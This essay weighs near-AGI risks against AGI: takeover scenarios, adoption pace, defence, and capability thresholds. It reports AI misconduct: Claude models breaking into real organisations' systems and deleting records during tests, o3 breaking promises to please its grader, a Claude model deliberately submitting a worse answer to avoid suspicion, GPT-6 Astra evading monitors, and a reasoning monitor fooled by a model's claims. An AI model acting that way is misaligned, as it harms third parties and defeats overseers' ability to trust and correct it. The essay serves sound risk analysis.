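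The calculation depends on people noticing each mistake and understanding what it means. Karnofsky expected warning signs but doubted they would be enough, since people in a civil war can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. A reader replied that civil wars divide people, whereas nearly everyone would have a reason to unite against an AI takeover. The point about motives is fair, but people often fail to cooperate even when they have good reasons to.

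Near-AGI systems also lack some of the abilities that Karnofsky's scenario needs. His AIs rent property, manage money and carry out a plan over a long period. The AI that ran a shop in San Francisco ran it badly, and a million copies of it would mostly make the same mistakes. AIs could recruit people to fill some of these gaps, as a criminal who misuses an AI does. But unlike the criminal, who chose the crime and wants it to succeed, a recruit might take the money and call the police.

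Running many copies of a system can make up for slowness and for some kinds of unreliability, but it doesn't help much when every copy lacks the same ability. A near-AGI system that was poor only at, say, recognising faces might pose almost as great a risk of loss of control as AGI, while one that couldn't plan more than a week ahead or keep a secret would pose much less.

### Grace's doubts about motives

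Karnofsky's argument covers whether AIs could take control, not how likely they are to try. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) divides the usual case for catastrophe into three claims: superhuman AI will pursue goals, those goals will be bad for people, and AI will be able to take control. Several of Grace's objections to the first two claims also apply to weaker systems.

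The word "goal" can mean different things. A utility maximiser always does whatever would best achieve its goal, so it has a reason to want almost any resource that might help. Other systems work towards a goal without taking every opportunity to achieve it. Grace imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting, as a manager would, and never considers manipulating everyone's brains because it has no tendency to do such things. Businesses might prefer this kind of AI, for the same reason that many employers prefer staff who follow the rules.

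Short-term goals are also less dangerous, because an AI that doesn't care what happens years from now has little reason to spend years gathering power. Similarly, someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend their time on the clock getting rich enough to hire a better coach.

Grace questions the common view that an AI with slightly wrong values would be disastrous. Its proponents often imagine an AI whose values leave out something important, such as a dislike of boredom. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. AI trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose, and an AI that learned values from large amounts of data might come similarly close to the right ones. Grace allows for an important exception, where training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have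 the right values, because its real goals could be almost anything.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work already answers some of these points and that stating the case for catastrophe slightly differently avoids the others. They also think current methods of aligning AI with human intentions are probably not good enough.

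In one future Grace sketched, customers mostly wanted systems that turned an input into an output, as image generators do, and agents were a small part of the economy. That now looks less likely, because companies are building enough data centres to run millions of agents. Those agents may or may not have dangerous goals, but by 2026 there was some evidence about how they behave when nobody has told them exactly where to stop.

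### Four break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside company. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the models were online. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

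| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used login details from a computer that installed it to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
| An internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to unrelated organisations | Decided it was in a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
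| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic had disclosed the first three in July and described them as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless, meaning they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm.

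Its experiments with Mythos 5 support this. Researchers edited the evidence the model saw and reran it from various points in the incident. With clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could apparently reach the right conclusion but was less likely to do so when that conclusion got in the way of the task.

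Opus 4.7 responded better to evidence, going ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination with other AIs and no goal beyond the assigned task. This behavior is far from Karnofsky's scenario and fits Grace's picture of AIs with short-term goals quite well. It also shows that short-term goals can lead an AI to seek resources. Mythos 5 was only trying to finish an exercise, but it looked for money to pay for a phone number that it needed to register an account.

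The incidents also illustrate shared mistakes. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. In another test, Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. A different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

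Anthropic had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and asked the models to hack something, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. However, the misconfiguration doesn't explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also mentions OpenAI's disclosure in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

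When Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic was also judging its own products, but METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

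### Models that please their grader

A model trained by reinforcement learning with an automated grader might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model cares about what its grader rewards or what its company's leaders want. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model cares only about what the leaders want,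 it should break the promise more often after reading that they prefer a finished task. If it cares only about the grader, it should break the promise less often after reading those same documents.

Højmark and colleagues trained these beliefs into the model because a capable model might treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They ran the experiment on two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of the same training run. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

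| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions sided with the grader, and the later one did so far more strongly. This increase seems to be specific to graders, rather than a result of the later version becoming better at absorbing documents in general. In a related set of coding tests, the influence of other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed little when the grader wasn't involved.

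The experiment used versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so it doesn't show how often released models would do this. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because aiming for whatever the grader rewards works on many different tasks. They also doubt that ordinary safety training would remove it, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks, which leaves nothing for the training to correct.

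Wanting a high score is quite different from wanting to overthrow humanity, and copies that each want a good score on their own task have no obvious reason to conspire. But the finding weakens one of Grace's more reassuring possibilities, that AIs trained to share human values will turn out to share them as far as anyone can tell. A model that pleases graders would look well-behaved in every test its developers graded correctly, and nobody would know how it would act once no one was grading it. It might also want high scores only to avoid being modified, and then it would have no reason to keep behaving well once people could no longer modify it.

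A near-AGI system could also have a reason to hide things. Højmark and colleagues cite a case documented by Anthropic in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic found no such concealment in the four break-ins. Deceiving people once about one task is much easier than keeping a secret for months, but the case shows that the tendency can already appear in near-AGI systems.

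### Accidents and lasting loss of control

All the incidents so far are accidents that people could largely recover from. Anthropic could stop the models, notify the organisations they had attacked and change how it ran its tests. Some of the damage, such as the deleted records, may have been permanent, but loss of control becomes lasting only when people try to correct or stop an AI and can't.

Stopping the models was easier than noticing what they had done. The incident involving Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August, after its first search had missed it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. An AI trying to hide would presumably have been harder to find.

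Accidents don't require copies of a model to coordinate, so they become more likely as the number of copies grows. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs in which a model entered a real system, or roughly one in 23,500. If ordinary work were a thousand times safer and 100 million agents each did one long task a day, there would still be about four such break-ins a day. The true rate in ordinary use could be far lower, but with this many agents, even very rare mistakes would happen routinely.

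Near-AGI systems can therefore already cause much of the accidental harm that an AGI could cause by entering computer systems it shouldn't. Lasting loss of control, however, probably depends on AGI, or something very near it, much more than misuse does. To keep operating against determined opposition, an AI would have to pay for its own computers, plan for months, judge its situation correctly and avoid discovery. Today's models are weak at most of these tasks, and a system that was good at all of them would be close to AGI by most definitions.

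However, people could make it easier for an AI to take control by giving it power themselves. In Karnofsky's scenario, companies and governments have already given AIs a role in running businesses, robots and perhaps military drones. An AI in that position would have much less to take by force, and it could be difficult to replace even if it still lacked skills such as running a shop.

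## Slow adoption and defence as limits on impact

An AI that can do a job in a test changes very little until somebody uses it. This is the basis of the best-known general objection to forecasts of sudden upheaval, made by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The objection applies to AGI as much as to near-AGI systems, so it also affects how much the gap between them matters.

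### From invention to reorganised workplaces

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as "normal" technologies such as electricity and the internet did. They divide the process into stages. Invention develops new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product. Diffusion is its spread through the economy, as companies, laws and habits change to make good use of it.

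Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models were the invention and AI code editors were the product. Some early users then made simple apps for themselves. In the last stage, people might have most of their software custom-made.

Each stage of adoption takes time, and better AI shortens some stages much more than others. An insurer might need a year to get a product that assesses claims, a year to test it and three years to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and satisfy regulators. If AI could build the product overnight, the process would still take four years. Similarly, factory owners who replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

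### Why AGI might not be a milestone

In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't. A company that announces AGI has no equivalent proof. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will only be able to tell whether a system was transformative long after its release, because that depends on how people use it.

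They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world. People decide how much power an AI has. However capable an AI is, it can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless somebody lets it run trials on patients. If AGI is defined as AI that outperforms people at most jobs, then whether an AI qualifies depends partly on what society lets it do.

This view partly supports the case for studying near-AGI systems. If nothing special happens at AGI, there is no reason to begin the analysis there. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to have transformative effects long before it is fully humanlike, though they don't expect those effects to come quickly.

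They allow for one exception. If AI could improve itself without limit, its impact might jump in some ways even while most of the economy adopted it slowly. They want early warning of this, but point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI without being able to improve itself, or the reverse.

### The 2026 version

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but still think the pace of its impact will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. They rule out reading the original essay as a prediction that AI would disappoint, though it was easy to read that way.

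Their title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to capable systems changing society. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing down AI itself. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both seriously, and have founded a non-profit research group to do some of it.

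Sceptics doubt that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but ask how to make them faster, for instance by doing more of the testing on computers. In their view, slow adoption is partly a choice, and can be a bad one. They give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

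They also take AI's automation of AI research seriously enough to test it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. This is consistent with the gap Epoch AI and METR found between checkable and open-ended work, but it is little evidence of how AI is already speeding up research, mostly by helping people.

### How many businesses and workers use AI

According to the Census Bureau's latest figure, 25.0% of American workplaces use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The Federal Reserve (2026) put adoption at about 18% at the end of 2025. If adoption keeps rising by seven points a year, half of workplaces will use AI in about three and a half years.

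Comparisons with older figures are misleading because the Census Bureau's question has changed. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot only for its accounts counts. The Federal Reserve's growth figures for the old question imply a rate of just under 10%, so a good part of the apparent jump to 18% probably came from the new wording.

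The choice of survey matters even more. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which 69% said their business used AI. The Census Bureau found 18% over the same months. One reason for the difference is that the Census figure weights all businesses equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting businesses by number of employees raises the 18% to 32%.

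These percentages don't show how much each business uses AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) gives some idea, finding that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. Most of that 53% could probably lose access without much disruption to their work.

### Profits and productivity

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit. That is a low bar, and the share was the same as before even though the models had improved enormously. But profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness. If every accountancy firm uses AI to halve its costs and competition forces them all to halve their fees, their customers gain a lot but the firms may report no effect on profit.

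Productivity statistics should eventually capture that kind of gain. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so a large economy-wide boost is unlikely so far. A small one could go unnoticed, because productivity growth often moves by half a point or more for unrelated reasons.

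GDP is harder to interpret because building data centres also raises it. Lichtenberg reports that annual American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. Work on a new data centre counts towards GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Strong growth could therefore reflect expectations about AI rather than any benefit from it.

### Jobs

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, so AI has not caused mass joblessness. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in an economy with around 160 million jobs.

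That count could be too low or too high. It leaves out companies that stopped hiring or didn't replace people who left, and Goldman's own model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. But a company might also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against taking such explanations at face value. The monthly figures are also erratic. Lichtenberg reports that a separate count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, although AI systems had not become less capable over that period.

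Low unemployment may be a poor predictor of later job losses from AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until downturns. AI could therefore make many jobs unnecessary during good years, with the layoffs coming all at once in the next recession.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study, found signs that the later stages of adoption matter most. Of the businesses that use AI, 66% use it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs because of it. But businesses that had built AI into their operations and invested in the change tended to lose employees. Once the researchers accounted for this, workers' own use of AI was not linked to job losses. The study can't show that AI caused the losses, but the pattern is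 what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's stages.

These figures fit slow diffusion well, but they also fit the early part of a steep curve, because the weak-link model predicts little extra output until AI can do almost everything. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay from May 2026, similarly objects that impacts may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Several more years of flat productivity while AI took over most office tasks would be much better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

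### How defenders change the risk

Defenders can use AI too, which may reduce the risk that a more capable model adds. For example, one model might find 100 flaws in a hospital's software, and its successor 200. If nobody fixes any of them, attackers have twice as many ways in. If defenders get each model first and fix 90% of the flaws it finds, attackers are left with 10 flaws from the first model and 20 from the second. The number still doubles, but it rises by 10 instead of 100.

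Narayanan and Kapoor think the history of computer security is encouraging. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. One such tool, a fuzzer, feeds a program many unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download these tools, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The early internet is a less reassuring example, because for a while teenagers could knock major websites offline. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either.

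Defenders lose much of their advantage if they can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. If a software company learns of 100 serious flaws a month and can fix 50, its backlog grows by 50 a month. Something like this may have begun in autumn 2026. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes what people called "Black October", a rush of critical flaws disclosed in widely used software, and cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain. Many of those disclosures were good news, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can fix it.

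Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with the browser Firefox, whose developers publish some fixes before users receive them. GLM-5.3, a freely available model, turned these fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. If a victim visited a malicious website, the attacker could steal files from their computer. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

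This was a controlled test, and Lambert notes that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the website. But in this case the defenders' head start is only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, even if the best models are many months ahead of the ones criminals use.

### How long until anyone can download the ability

Once a company releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, it can't take the model back. The point when open-weight models catch up with the leading closed models is therefore an important deadline for defenders.

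*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) estimated this lag in October 2026 with an index of hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162). The best closed models had reached 171. The estimate is rough because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

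Other estimates are similar or shorter. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, shorter than in 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this Chinese model, whose weights were released in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as a model that Anthropic released in June. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that the same model was 93 days behind on general benchmarks.

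Whether six and a half months is long enough depends mainly on how quickly people install fixes. In the following example, all the figures except the lag are invented:

- **Month 0:** A closed model becomes able to break into a system that many hospitals use. Its developer warns the system's manufacturer.
- **Month 2:** The manufacturer releases a fix, and hospitals start installing it.
- **Month 6.5:** An open-weight model gains the same ability.

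If half of the unprotected hospitals install the fix every h months, the share still unprotected t months after its release is

2^(−t/h)

Hospitals have four and a half months to install the fix before the open-weight model arrives. The table shows how many hospitals are still unprotected when the model arrives and the average time hospitals are exposed to it, counting those never exposed as zero.

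| Time for half of the remaining hospitals to install the fix | Unprotected at month 6.5 | Unprotected a year later | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 2% | 1.5 months |
| 4.5 months | 50% | 8% | 3.2 months |
| 9 months | 71% | 28% | 9.2 months |

If hospitals in the bottom row installed fixes twice as fast, their average exposure would fall by almost two-thirds. Governments could achieve the same reduction by holding back open-weight models, but they would have to extend the lag from 6.5 to 20 months. Faster installation would also help against the next flaw and against attackers who already have access to a closed model.

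The example is optimistic in assuming that the developer notices the new ability on the first day, that the manufacturer can fix the system and that every hospital eventually installs the fix. Some medical equipment is too old to update. Hospitals can still protect themselves in other ways, such as disconnecting old machines from the internet or keeping backups that let them recover within hours.

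Criminals' access to a model like GLM-5.3 has not caused a catastrophe so far. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos to everyone, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. After Black October he largely stood by this, but he was nervous and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. A few months without a disaster is weak evidence, since GLM-5.3 scores slightly below Mythos Preview and criminals need time to learn to use it.

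### Harms that don't wait for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse. A criminal doesn't have to retrain thousands of employees or wait for a regulator's approval before using AI to attack a bank.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, goes further in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of change, and that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on the most cautious ones. For example, hospitals have been slow to trust AI tools that predict sepsis, and one such tool missed two-thirds of cases. But 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by their hospital.

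Many people can use AI without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session.

More importantly, it argues that AI could speed up research at AI companies while most businesses are still using older products, because AI companies are expert users and face little regulation. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has started. AI Futures Project expects this acceleration to lead to superintelligence, which could then help remove the other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to relax regulations.

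Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For computer security, they want schools, hospitals and power companies to get the AI-assisted testing that technology companies already have. For biology, they recommend screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking access to dangerous materials.

They prefer this to nonproliferation, or trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that restrictions can delay the spread by only a few months. To delay it longer, governments would have to control which models companies release and perhaps what researchers publish. If a cheaper way to train models then defeated the controls, a society that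 had relied on them would be badly prepared.

Still, a few months can be valuable if defenders use them, as the hospital example shows. Resilience also depends on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that a hospital will take years to use AI well, and there is little reason to expect it to adopt AI for security much faster. They admit that governments have done little to build resilience so far, partly because it requires many agencies to work together, while restricting AI companies may take only a presidential order.

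Resilience protects less fully against rapid progress inside an AI company. Backups help a bank recover whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI that has escaped its developer's control. But if a company's models improved in a month as much as they used to in a year, defenders could be preparing for abilities that were already out of date. Kapoor and colleagues want a range of defences alongside resilience, including work on making AI do what people intend and better measurements of how far AI research has been automated.

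### Which impacts adoption slows

Slow adoption delays most of AI's effects on output and employment, as well as benefits such as new medicines. In these areas, the difference between a near-AGI system and AGI may be barely noticeable for several years. A company that needs five years to reorganise around a near-AGI system will still be reorganising if AGI arrives in the second year. However, AGI might shorten the process if it could learn a company's procedures as a new employee does. Electricity and computers could never do that, so the history of their adoption is a poor guide to how much time it would save.

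Slow adoption also limits some risks. With fewer agents at work, there are fewer accidents, and an AI that tried to take control would start with less power.

A few people using AI for hacking, fraud or codebreaking can do a lot of harm, so slow adoption by everyone else offers no protection. Biological attacks are harder mainly because they require laboratory work and materials, which would still be obstacles even if every business used AI. Slow adoption also has little effect on AI research, because the companies that build the models are the first to use them.

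Slow adoption can even make misuse more harmful by delaying defence. A criminal can start using a new open-weight model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may still be waiting for approval to replace the computers that the criminal attacks.

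## Setting risk thresholds before AGI arrives

A hospital that waits until a dangerous AI exists to replace its vulnerable computers will be exposed until the work is done. An AI company that waits until then to build safeguards has the same problem. Both need to start earlier, and if dangerous abilities can arrive before AGI, neither can use AGI's arrival as the signal to start. They need a capability threshold for each dangerous ability, meaning a tested level at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards.

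### The lead-time rule

Suppose a measured ability doubles every d months and safeguards against it take L months to build. The ability doubles L/d times during the work, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). For the safeguards to be ready in time, the work must start when the ability stands at

2^(−L/d)

of the dangerous level. If d is 4 and L is 12, the ability doubles three times during the work, so the work must start at one eighth of the dangerous level.

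For example, suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the length of task it can complete doubles every four months, and the developer needs twelve months to prepare. The developer should then start work when its models can complete five-hour tasks. If it waits until they can complete 20-hour tasks, half the dangerous level, it will have only four months left.

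The rule doesn't depend on AGI, but it works only for measures that can keep doubling, such as time horizons, not for test scores that stop at 100%. It also assumes steady growth. If Yudkowsky is right about critical thresholds, some abilities could go from almost nothing to dangerous without spending any time at one eighth of the dangerous level. Nobody knows exactly what that level is. If it could be anywhere between 20 and 80 hours, a developer who wants to be ready in the worst case has to start preparing when the time horizon reaches two and a half hours, which is four months earlier.

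### Reasons to start even sooner

Faster progress lowers the starting point. The table assumes that safeguards take 12 months and that the dangerous level is 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Share of the dangerous level at which to start | Task length at which to start |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 35% | 14 hours |
| 4.7 months | 17% | 6.8 hours |
| 4 months | 12.5% | 5 hours |
| 2 months | 1.6% | 38 minutes |

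AISI moved from the first row to the second when it revised its estimate for cybersecurity tasks. Under the old estimate, a developer whose models could manage ten-hour tasks would have had four months before it needed to start, but under the new one it should have started more than two months earlier.

Progress can also speed up after work on safeguards has begun. If a developer starts when an ability is at one eighth of the dangerous level, and the doubling time then falls from four months to three, the ability becomes dangerous after nine months, and safeguards that take twelve months to build are three months late.

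Tests that understate ability have a similar effect. If a model's true ability is twice what the tests show, the developer must start when tests show one sixteenth instead of one eighth. Testers can underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or too little time, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to avoid such underestimates as a feature that developers' policies share.

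A model might also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform in tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

Finally, a company's staff use a model before the public does. No criminals were involved in the break-ins during security tests, so some safeguards have to be ready by the first internal run. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed at least somewhat that AGI companies should assess risks before releasing a model, and 94% that they should also do so before training it.

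Outsiders have a harder task because they can test only released models. If those are I months behind the company's best internal model, and true ability is u times measured ability, the starting point for outsiders is

2^(−(L + I)/d) / u

If L is 12, d and I are both 4, and u is 2, this is 1/32 of the dangerous level, or 75 minutes in the example.

The right time to start slow measures may already have passed. If AI abilities double every four months, a hospital that needs 18 months to replace its computers should start when those abilities reach about 1/23 of the dangerous level. It can still shorten the job, for instance by choosing suppliers and getting approval in advance. Cutting the time needed from 12 months to six raises the starting point from 12.5% to 35% of the dangerous level, which gives people much more evidence before they have to commit to anything expensive.

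### What early action costs

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might be very dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models being monitored.

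Delaying or restricting a model also deprives the public of its benefits, which can include better security. A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask a model for exactly the same thing, so limits meant to stop the criminal can also block the hospital. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses.

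Safeguards that detect rare events also raise many false alarms. Suppose a model receives a million tasks a day, ten of them dangerous, and a monitor catches all ten but wrongly stops one in every 1,000 harmless tasks. The monitor would interrupt about 1,000 harmless tasks a day, and 99% of its alarms would be false. A risk threshold can cause a larger false alarm if a company delays a model for months because of an ability that turns out to be useless to criminals.

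Work on near-AGI risks can also take researchers away from risks that only AGI would bring. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and making AGI safe would take them 300 person-years, or three years. If 40 of them spend the first year on hacking and biological risks, the job takes about five months longer. That delay could matter a great deal if AGI arrives after three years and two months, before the work is finished. Better monitoring and isolation probably help with both kinds of risk, so time spent on them sets back the AGI work less, but screening DNA orders does little to stop an AI from deceiving its developers.

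Governments that act before there is clear evidence of a risk may adopt measures that are useless or unnecessary. But if they wait for clear evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and 95 other experts first published in January 2025 at the request of 30 countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

### When early action is worth it

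An example with invented numbers illustrates the dilemma. Suppose early safeguards cost $2 billion, including the benefits people lose through delay. Without them, there is some chance that criminals will use a new AI ability to do $100 billion of damage. The safeguards would prevent half of that damage on average.

| Chance of the damage without early action | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from acting early | Better choice |
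|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $2 billion + $5 billion = $7 billion | Act early |
| 2% | $2 billion | $2 billion + $1 billion = $3 billion | Wait |

If p is the chance of the damage, H its size, e the fraction that early safeguards prevent and C their cost, acting early is worthwhile when

p × e × H > C

Here the two choices are equally good when p is 4%. Two experts who put the chance at 3% and 5% would therefore recommend opposite policies, although hardly any evidence could show which was right. The comparison also treats all losses as money. Many people would accept a higher expected cost to reduce the chance of a disaster that nobody could recover from, such as a lasting loss of control.

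Competition can reverse the result. Suppose a rival is about to sell the same ability without safeguards. Criminals could then switch models, so early safeguards would prevent only a tenth of the damage. Even with a 10% chance of the damage, the safeguards would save an expected $1 billion and cost $2 billion.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully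 increase.

The argument may be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them. In the example, safeguards at every company would prevent half the damage, but no company gains much by adopting them first. This is one of the better reasons for setting thresholds in law.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

The idea of agreeing on thresholds in advance predates all the models that have crossed them. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies specify risk thresholds beforehand, commit to safeguards at each one and be prepared to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published the first version of its framework that December.

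The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. The table paraphrases them.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
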